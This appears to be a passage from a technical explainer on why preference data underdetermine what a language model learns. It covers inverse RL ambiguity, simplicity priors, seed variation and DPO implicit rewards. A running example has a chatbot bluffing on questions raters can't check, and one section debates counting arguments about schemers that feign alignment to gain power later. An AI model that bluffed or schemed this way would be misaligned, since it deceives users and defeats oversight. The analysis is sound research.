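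In the bluffing example, suppose a chatbot answers uncheckable questions honestly with probability q and bluffs otherwise. It loses 1 − q on average if the developers want honesty, and q if they want bluffs. The larger of these losses is smallest when q is 1/2, so the most cautious chatbot would bluff at random half the time, which hardly anyone wants. Caution works better if there is a reasonable compromise. If a labelled guess were worth 0.8 to either kind of developer, a chatbot that always gave one would lose at most 0.2.

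Lazzati and Metelli call the loss that remains in the worst case the "uninformativeness" of the data for the application. It is 0.5 in the example without the labelled guess and 0.2 with it. This measure is more useful to a developer than the yes-or-no test in Theorem 77, since a small remaining loss may be acceptable. They also found that when the application is to choose a reward, the most cautious choice may not fit the data. If the data narrow some quantity to either 0 or 10, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 5, which the data rule out. Definition 75 doesn't allow a bias to make such a choice.

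### Narrowing the candidates

Another way to weaken the theorem is to assume something about the true reward. Skalse and Abate point out that this doesn't help much with transfer to a new environment if the learner may still choose any reward that fits the data. For a wide range of demonstrators, the ambiguity described in the previous section affects every true reward. But the existence of a bad reward that fits doesn't show that a learner would choose it.

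The paper concedes that restricting both the true reward and the learner's choice to the same smaller set can remove the ambiguity. In the extreme case, the set contains only one reward, so there is no other reward to confuse it with. A less extreme example is the set of rewards that are nonzero on only one transition, such as the reward of a mouse in a maze that cares only about the final step to a piece of cheese. Potential shaping would also put rewards on other steps, so no two rewards in this set differ by shaping.

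Other restrictions remove only part of the ambiguity. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action rules out S′-redistribution on its own, but it leaves one free number per state in Cao and colleagues' formula.

Skalse and Abate attach two conditions to any such restriction. The learner must always return a reward from the restricted set, and the true reward must be in that set. A developer can design the learner to meet the first condition. The second depends on what people want, and the data may not show whether it holds, because a reward outside the set can fit them just as well. If the mouse also dislikes a damp corner of the maze, a learner that assumes a single rewarded step might find no reward in the set that fits the data, or it might settle on the wrong step.

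The appendix also sketches a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to some set, and the learner chooses from this set whenever one of its members fits the data. If the ambiguity within the set is harmless, the learner will succeed at least 95% of the time. Skalse and Abate give the example of a learner that prefers simple rewards in a world where the true reward is likely to be simple.

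This is the formal version of the optimistic case for inductive bias, and it is compatible with Theorem 77. Optimists and pessimists can accept both results and still disagree about whether the biases of real learners match what people want.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Simplicity is an obvious candidate for a bias that might match. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a bias towards simplicity could separate a person's values from their errors. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and confusions. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and must infer p and R from it. To make this easier, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

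Without further assumptions, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward. Someone who loses at chess every week may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, since a strange enough planner can account for their behaviour there too.

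Armstrong and Mindermann then add a preference for simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They describe three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner is just a record of what the person does in each situation.
- The person wants only to do whatever they in fact do. Each action they take scores 1 and every other action scores 0, and the planner picks the highest score.
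- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner picks the lowest score.

These explanations are absurd, but they are about as short as an explanation can be. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour, which takes only a very short extra instruction. Adding this instruction to the simplest explanation gives a program for the behaviour that is barely longer. Each degenerate explanation adds only a few more instructions to that program, so it can't be much longer than the simplest explanation either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

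We can also take a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, reverse the sign of every value, and have the planner reverse the signs back. The new explanation produces the same behaviour, and its program is only a few symbols longer. An account of what a person wants is therefore about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite.

A strict preference for simplicity might still favour the sensible version. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so if the mirror image needed ten more bits, it would be about a thousand times less likely. But differences this small depend on the programming language used to measure length, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

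Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a complete account of human error would have to include many details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about what counts as irrational, and centuries of work have produced no simple procedure for deciding.

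These points show that a sensible explanation is long, but not that a much shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complicated too, and people's actual values and errors might be the shortest explanation of it. The conjecture is therefore the weakest part of the argument, though the mirror-image result doesn't depend on it.

The result matters for ratings as well as behaviour. In the previous section, unlimited comparisons on uncheckable prompts ruled out goodness because the learner assumed that raters prefer what they value, apart from random noise. If the learner drops that assumption, goodness fits the comparisons again, since the raters may value honesty but fail to spot bluffs. Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either explanation, because both need an account of which questions raters can't check and differ only in whether it describes the raters' errors or their values.

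To choose between such explanations, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as a mistake, that observation alone can't supply.

### Does reading human text help?

A pretrained language model has a much richer bias than a preference for short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people can judge one another's motives because they share normative assumptions, and a model might learn these from human writing. That writing contains an enormous number of judgements that separate a person's goal from their error, such as "She meant to catch the train but misread the timetable."

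In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considered this possibility and pointed out that the formal result still applies, because writing is also behaviour. One of the simplest explanations of everything people do and write is that they are always rational and choose what they write for its effect, like a dishonest politician giving a speech. A learner that accepted this explanation could predict psychology papers without treating them as information about psychology.

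Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for the learner to start using the rest of human literature as evidence. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the learner makes large mistakes on cases the labels don't cover. For example, paying more for a chocolate because of an irrelevant number is formally very similar to paying more because it tastes better. A more intelligent learner would have the same trouble, because the categories are not well defined.

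Experiments with language models offer some support for the optimistic scenario. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer people's preferences from the sets of objects they chose. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its inferences across 47 such observations had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. The model evidently shared many human assumptions about what choices reveal.

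GPT-4o also predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do, a mistake that earlier psychological research had found people make about each other. Liu and colleagues used a dataset of people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and asked models to predict the choices. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble that paid more on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48.

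A learner with this assumption would tend to mistake errors for preferences. If raters picked a bluff because they couldn't check it, the learner might infer that they liked bluffs. The experiments can't show how much of the assumption came from pretraining, because the models had also been through post-training. They also don't show that a reward model would use its knowledge of human error when scoring responses, since a network can contain knowledge that has little effect on a particular output.

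Pretraining on human text answers the argument about bare simplicity, because the resulting bias contains a good deal of information about people. Theorem 77 still applies, however, because the human assumptions in the model are another inductive bias. They may be right about uncheckable questions, but comparisons on checkable ones can't show whether they are.

### Evidence from outside the training data

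High scores on held-out comparisons of the same kind don't show what a model's inductive bias favours on questions that ordinary raters can't check, so a developer needs other evidence. Experts could look up the answers to some such questions, which the developer would keep out of training. If a model trained only on checkable questions answers "I don't know" to 95 of 100 of the expert-checked ones, that is good evidence that its bias favours honesty on them. It is weaker evidence about questions that even the experts can't answer, because the model may respond differently to those.

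It would also help to know in advance which training choices lead to which biases. This is one of the problems that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to work on. It asks which optimisers and architectures most strongly tilt a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour.

Another possibility is to look at how a model reaches its answers. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and sends the money to the winner. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. The two motives are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same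 action.

An observer could distinguish the two cases by looking at her reasoning. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above 50%. In the other, she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below 50%. But to see this reasoning in a brain or a neural network, the observer has to know which parts represent the cards and which represent Bob, and those parts are not labeled.

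## The dispute over counting the solutions that fit the data

Writers on AI safety use the term "counting argument" for the inference that if many solutions fit the training data and most of them are bad, training will probably produce a bad one. They disagree about whether the argument provides any evidence.

In the bluffing example, suppose that raters can't check answers on 20 topics. A policy can either admit ignorance or bluff on each topic, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, policies that behave identically on checkable questions. If training picked one of them at random, the chance of getting the one that is candid on all 20 topics would be about one in a million. A policy that bluffs on all 20 would be just as unlikely, and a typical policy would bluff on about ten topics in no particular pattern. If we count general rules instead of complete policies, and the only two rules are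 "always be candid" and "bluff when nobody can check", the chance of candour is one half.

### Schemers and overfitters

The best-known counting argument is about scheming, which is more drastic than bluffing. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to get power later for some goal beyond the training task. A model that simply wants what training rewards needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these would give it a reason to do well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

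Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't put much weight on it. Its most natural reading assumes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, is equally likely to arrive at any of the models that score well. SGD repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on a small batch of examples. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of SGD can halve the number of goals remaining. Only 100 extra steps would then overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have a million.

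Carlsmith does defend the "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so unless we have a good reason to think training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal. It also applies only to models that pursue goals, and only if scheming would serve those goals.

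*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues against both versions. On overfitting, its example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. A function can fit those problems perfectly and still give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the unseen problems right, but the trained network did generalise.

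Networks can also reach bad solutions, which fit the training data but generalize poorly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these bad solutions but ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

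This objection is decisive against the strict argument, because SGD clearly isn't equally likely to find every function that fits the data. Belrose and Pope think it also refutes the hazy argument, and they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith compares SGD to a man, Bob, who ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town had ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting the options would have led us to guess wrongly about his leisure, but we learn little from this about what he likes to eat. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if the same preference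 would prevent both. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, and some people think that schemers' goals could be simpler.

The bluffing example shows why Carlsmith is right about this. Networks generalise well to new examples of the kind they trained on, but the candid and bluffing policies both do that, so they would score the same on fresh checkable questions. The evidence against overfitting therefore doesn't favour either policy. It also can't support a figure as low as 0.1% for schemers, which would do well on such tests too.

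Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all. They regard a goal as a way of describing behaviour, with no further fact about what the system is "really" aiming at. To the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, given that natural selection would reward both equally, they answer that training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals help to explain behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. The disagreement matters for schemers but not for bluffing, because chatbots are quite likely to meet questions that raters couldn't check, and the two policies behave differently on those questions.

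### Weighting the count

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, replied in the comments on the essay that it counts the wrong things. He agrees that counting functions gives absurd results, and instead counts programs, with the usual rule that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A program that draws a straight line through some points needs few bits, while one that memorises every point needs many, so this count predicts that networks will generalise.

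Hubinger then applies the same method to schemers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the simplest aligned goal takes 12 bits to specify and the simplest complete goal for a schemer takes 15. The aligned goal is then eight times as likely as that particular schemer. But suppose also that 8 bits are enough to make a goal long-term, and that every way of specifying the rest of the goal produces a schemer. Schemers as a group then get a share of 2⁻⁸, against 2⁻¹² for aligned goals, so they are 16 times as likely. If the aligned goal took only 6 bits, it would be four times as likely as all the schemers together.

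The argument is valid, but it depends on how many bits each kind of goal takes to specify, and nobody has measured this in a neural network. One of the essay's two authors replied that reasoning about abstract computer programs may not apply to neural networks at all. Hubinger concedes that real networks aren't biased purely toward simplicity, though he considers simplicity a reasonable first approximation.

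A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about circles, to explain the general difficulty. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. A "random chord" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it.

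A commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space we might choose. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs quite easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it deserves less weight the further it is from how training works. That seems a fair assessment of the hazy argument, which gives us a reason to investigate a possibility but loses force as we learn more about what training selects.

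### Training as sampling

A count that closely reflected training would weight each solution by how often training finds it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured these weights for small networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Joar Skalse, who led the work on partial identifiability, was a co-author.

A network with random parameters already computes some function before any training. If we draw the parameters many times, some functions come up far more often than others, because more parameter settings produce them. These frequencies form a prior over functions, written P(f). Now discard every random network that makes a mistake on the training set S. Among those that remain, the probability of a function f is

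P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Training cannot change the relative odds of two functions that both fit, if it works like this kind of sampling. If random networks were candid three times as often as they bluffed, and both policies fitted the data, about three times as many runs would end up candid as bluffing. This would be true even if both were extremely rare among random networks.

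To test whether SGD behaves this way, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then recorded each network's answers on 100 other images and treated each pattern of answers as a different function. All 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns (about 10³⁰) are compatible with a perfect score in training, and more than half of them have between 47 and 53 errors.

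Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times from different random starting points and compared the results with a million samples from an approximation to P(f | S). In both cases, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the samples. They found similar agreement with other optimisers, other kinds of network, and data that included film reviews. The choice of optimiser and its settings made small but measurable differences. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), had reported the same pattern for networks learning simple logical functions.

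The argument for overfitting is wrong because, although only a tiny minority of the functions that fit the data generalise, far more parameter settings produce them than produce the rest. This supports part of Hubinger's position, since it shows that a properly weighted count can predict what training does.

But we can't infer the weights for candour and bluffing from the experiment. The 100 test images were of the same kind as the training images, so the experiment measured how concentrated the solutions were on familiar inputs. The networks also started from random parameters, whereas post-training starts from a pretrained model. The relevant frequencies are therefore those of the solutions near that model, and we have no reason to expect them to match the frequencies for randomly initialised networks.

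### The same loss with different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, tested a small language model on unfamiliar inputs. They trained it on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which follow two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b. Then they gave it prompts such as abaa, which already break the rule about order. A model can still follow the other rule by adding two b's.

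Such prompts have zero probability in the training data, so what a model does with them has no effect on its loss, even with unlimited data. On average over 20 random seeds, the trained models still made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, compared with none before training. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias. They also trained models with additional examples that either encouraged or discouraged making the numbers equal. These models reached the same test loss but made the numbers equal at very different rates.

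The average of 43.7% shows that the bias is real, but not how closely the runs agreed. Every run could have followed the rule somewhat less than half the time, or some could have followed it nearly always and others almost never.

In practice, an important prompt may be rare in training rather than absent. Reizinger and colleagues study this case for in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They prove that, given an idealised model with this ability and any tolerance, they can construct another model that gets the task wrong but whose predictions are within that tolerance of the original's on average. The two models' most likely answers differ only after very long prompts full of examples, which are so rare that the difference hardly affects the average.

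The same could happen with bluffing. Suppose one training example in a million is an unanswerable question, and the right response is to admit this. If a model gives the admission a probability of 1% instead of 50%, its loss on that example rises by log(50), or about 3.9, but its average loss rises by about 0.000004. Unlimited data would reveal the difference, but a developer comparing two training runs would probably never notice it.

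Reizinger and colleagues also point out that two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, and then respond differently to the same fine-tuning. They cite an experiment in which transformers with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. So even if two base models appear equally good, fine-tuning them on the same preference data may produce chatbots that behave differently.

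### Training again with a different seed

The simplest way to measure practical underdetermination is to repeat a training run with a different random seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this 100 times, fine-tuning BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run used the same pretrained model and data, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

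On new examples similar to their training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on a shortcut that usually works, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on the shortcut will label it as implied. Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

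Performance was reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories. In the sixth, which contained the examples where all the words match but the shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from about 5% to 55%. The data and the pretrained model together determined most of what BERT learned, but whether it used the shortcut depended largely on chance. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the models fell into two groups, one using grammar and the other using the shortcut. The groups occupied separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

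Part of any difference between seeds comes from the limited size of the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times on another task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation would remain with unlimited test data. McCoy and colleagues' range of 0% to 66.2% is much too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples.

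*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* made this kind of experiment a general procedure in 2020. Researchers retrain a model after changing something arbitrary, such as the random seed, and check that its ordinary test score stays the same. Then they apply stress tests, which might compare performance across groups of people, use data from a new source, or alter individual inputs.

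The procedure helps distinguish two causes of failure. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, and an image classifier can learn to look for the ink. If the ink improves its predictions in training, every run should learn to use it and fail in the same way when it's absent. If the data merely don't rule out a shortcut, some runs may learn it and others may not. In the bluffing example, raters who approve of bluffs are like the ink, while a lack of uncheckable questions could make runs differ.

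These experiments used models that choose from a few labels, so they are weak evidence about how much chatbots vary after reinforcement learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. Kim and Choi trained two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which another model judged and scored. They made the judge favor one animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants, and tested whether the model being trained would pick up this preference from the scores alone.

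For each seed, Kim and Choi did two training runs from the same starting point, with judges that preferred different animals. After 80 steps, they compared how likely the two models were to name each animal. They ran 46 valid versions of the experiment, each with 8 to 28 pairs of runs, and found reliable transfer in 17 at a 5% false-discovery rate. The table gives three of the results for Llama, where the judges had acquired their preferences through fine-tuning and the lists were made of syllables. The shift is the relative change in the odds of naming one animal rather than the other, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.

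| Animals that the two judges preferred | Average shift towards the judge's animal | 95% interval | Pairs of runs that shifted that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter and beaver | 5% | 4% to 7% | 15 of 16 |
| Elephant and tiger | 6% | −3% to 15% | 10 of 20 |
| Sloth and lemur | 18% | 9% to 28% | 14 of 16 |

The average shift was almost the same in both experiments, but the seeds agreed on the direction for otters and beavers and split evenly for elephants and tigers. A single pair of runs for elephants and tigers would have been as likely to show a shift in one direction as in the other. The preferences also moved for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal. The standard deviation of the movement shared by both runs in a pair was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect Kim and Choi were looking for.

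The model behind the judge also mattered. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, even though that judge had the same favourite animal.

The effects are small. In the otter and sloth experiments, the animals that the models named hardly changed. The figures also describe the difference between two judges, so they don't directly measure how much a chatbot's honesty would vary under one judge. They do show that a side effect of reinforcement learning can be consistent across seeds in one setting and erratic in a very similar one, which makes it risky to generalise from a single run. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda still lists the question of how much generalisation depends on random initialisation as an open problem.

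### When every run agrees

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot ten times with different seeds, and all ten versions admit ignorance on uncheckable questions. If one run in four produced a model that bluffs, the chance of ten runs in a row producing none would still be about 6%. At 95% confidence, ten agreeing runs show only that fewer than about 26% of runs would turn out differently. With 100 agreeing runs, that limit falls to about 3%.

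Those figures cover only the factors that the developer varied. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model ten times, so the easiest test leaves out the pretraining seed, which mattered a lot in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models and may matter here too.

Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the chatbot had learned the right thing, because raters who approve of bluffs, or a strong inductive bias, can make every run bluff. To check, the developer needs correct answers from another source.

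McCoy and colleagues could check their models against correct answers, at least for the familiar kind of example. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. A few of those 526 were probably mislabeled. Others required counting or knowing how long a forearm is, and none of the 100 seeds produced a model that could do this.

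## Rewards implicit in a language model

A finished chatbot usually has no separate component that holds a reward, so critics can object that it contains nothing for the ambiguity theorems to apply to. Part of the answer is that we can use the chatbot's probabilities before and after fine-tuning to calculate a reward for which the fine-tuned chatbot is the best possible policy. It is harder to say what we can learn about the network from that reward.

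### From a reward to a policy and back

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) turned this calculation into a training method, usually called DPO. They begin with the standard aim of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before RLHF. For a single prompt x, the new policy π should maximise

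Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The logarithm is the penalty for straying. It is large for responses that π gives much more often than the reference policy π_ref, and β sets its weight.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

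Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the quantity that π should maximise turns it into

β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π*(y|x)).

The policy can't affect Z(x). The remaining sum is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

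The formula for r is the identity behind DPO. It writes the reward in terms of two policies, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons, like the constant c(x) earlier. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly until β log(π/π_ref) predicts which responses the raters preferred. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the policy's implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order.

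Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model answers an uncheckable question by admitting ignorance 20% of the time and bluffing 80%. After fine-tuning, it does each half the time. With β = 1, the implicit reward is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, for the admission and log(0.5/0.8), or about −0.47, for the bluff. The difference is 1.39 in favour of honesty. With β = 0.1 the difference would be only 0.14, so the size of the implicit reward means little without the value of β.

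Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be put in the form β log(π/π_ref) by adding a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore inherits the ambiguity of the comparisons, even though it has no separate reward network. If the comparisons all come from checkable questions, the candid policy and the bluffing policy have the same loss, just as goodness and approval did for a reward model.

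But the identity doesn't show that the network represents or pursues a reward. For any policy that gives some probability to the same responses as the reference policy, we can define r as β log(π/π_ref). Then Z(x) equals 1, and the policy is automatically the best one for r. This is true of a model that learned purely by imitation, and it would be true of a table of random probabilities. The result resembles one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, in which a person wants only to do whatever they actually do.

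The implicit reward also depends on the choice of reference policy. The model in the example ended up admitting ignorance half the time. If we compare it with a different reference model that admits ignorance 80% of the time, the implicit reward is 1.39 higher for bluffing than for admitting ignorance. This difference changes sign between the two calculations even though the network is the same, so the network can't contain the implicit reward by itself.

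The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". This is true in the sense that we can use any language model to score responses, but it leaves open how well the scores generalize to responses outside the training data.

### Same comparisons, different rankings

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of scoring a response with a language model. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the network's hidden representation of the prompt and response, which is a long list of numbers. An implicit reward model uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score. Both started from the same language models and were trained on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

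In one experiment, the prompts were questions about whether the model agrees with some statement. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they labelled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the implicit models almost always scored a reworded disagreement above a reworded agreement.

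The training data didn't rule this out, because they never included the new wordings. Chance explains little of the result, since the figures are averages over four language models with three seeds each, and the standard deviation was below 4 percentage points.

To explain the result, Razin and colleagues worked out how one small training step changes the score of some other response. They simplified the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

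h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses, h is the representation of the other response, and the dot is an inner product, which is larger the more closely two lists of numbers line up. The other response gains if its representation is more like that of the preferred response. Since hidden representations tend to reflect meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains too.

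The formula for an implicit model compares the responses one word-piece at a time. Where the word-pieces match, similar contexts move the two responses' scores in the same direction. Where they differ, the scores can move in opposite directions, especially if either word-piece would have fitted in the other's place, because the probabilities of all possible word-pieces at a given position must sum to one. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, less probability remains for "Absolutely", although both express agreement.

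In the extreme case, where every response is a single word-piece and the representations are fixed, the researchers proved that an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen word-pieces stays at 50% throughout training, however well it fits the training data. An explicit model can do better if the representations are well organised, because it eventually ranks every pair correctly that the widest-margin boundary between preferred and rejected training responses would.

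Results on real datasets were more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on comparisons of either general chat responses or solutions to mathematics problems.

| Training comparisons | Test comparisons | Explicit model's accuracy | Implicit model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
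| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did badly when the topic stayed the same but the wording changed. After training on mathematics, they scored close to chance on another mathematics benchmark, where the explicit models did well. But after training on chat, they were about 10 points better than the explicit models at judging mathematics and code, which the theory doesn't explain. So we can't conclude that explicit models have the better inductive bias in general.

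Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones without becoming much more likely to write correct ones. This counts against another explanation for the implicit models' weakness, which is that raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also makes the language model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. A model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 if δ equals β. A model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could therefore learn to rank every correct answer above every wrong one while that chance stays below three in a billion.

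They tested this on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route around a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody expects an efficient general method for finding one. The implicit models classified unseen routes correctly 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, but could not produce a single correct route.

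The researchers also tested whether two smaller differences between the models explained the gap. Unlike explicit models, implicit models use the hidden representations partway through a response as well as the one at the end, and they subtract the reference policy's log probability. Giving explicit models the intermediate representations didn't eliminate the gap, and neither did removing the reference policy from implicit models.

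In the bluffing example, inductive bias therefore includes both what the network learned in pretraining and how the developer turns the network into a score. If the comparisons on checkable questions always reward the words "I don't know", an implicit model might reward those words but not other admissions of ignorance, such as "I can't find any record of that". Nobody has tested this case, but the paraphrasing experiment produced this kind of mistake.

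### Why equivalent methods give different chatbots

The identity seems to imply that a developer gets the same chatbot from DPO as from training a reward model and then maximising its score. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Their theorem assumes that the reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the policies do implicitly, and that training finds the exact optimum. Under these conditions, the two methods give the same policy for any set of comparisons, however small.

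An argument about information supports the same conclusion. A reward model gets all its information about the raters' preferences from their comparisons. Scoring new responses adds no human judgements, so using a reward model as an intermediate step can lose some of that information but can't add to it.

In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for conventional RLHF, but most later comparisons have favoured methods that use a reward model to score newly generated responses. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues removed as many other differences between the methods as they could.

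The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons and started from the same network, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, still preferred the online version's summaries. When they varied the number of human comparisons, the online version's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

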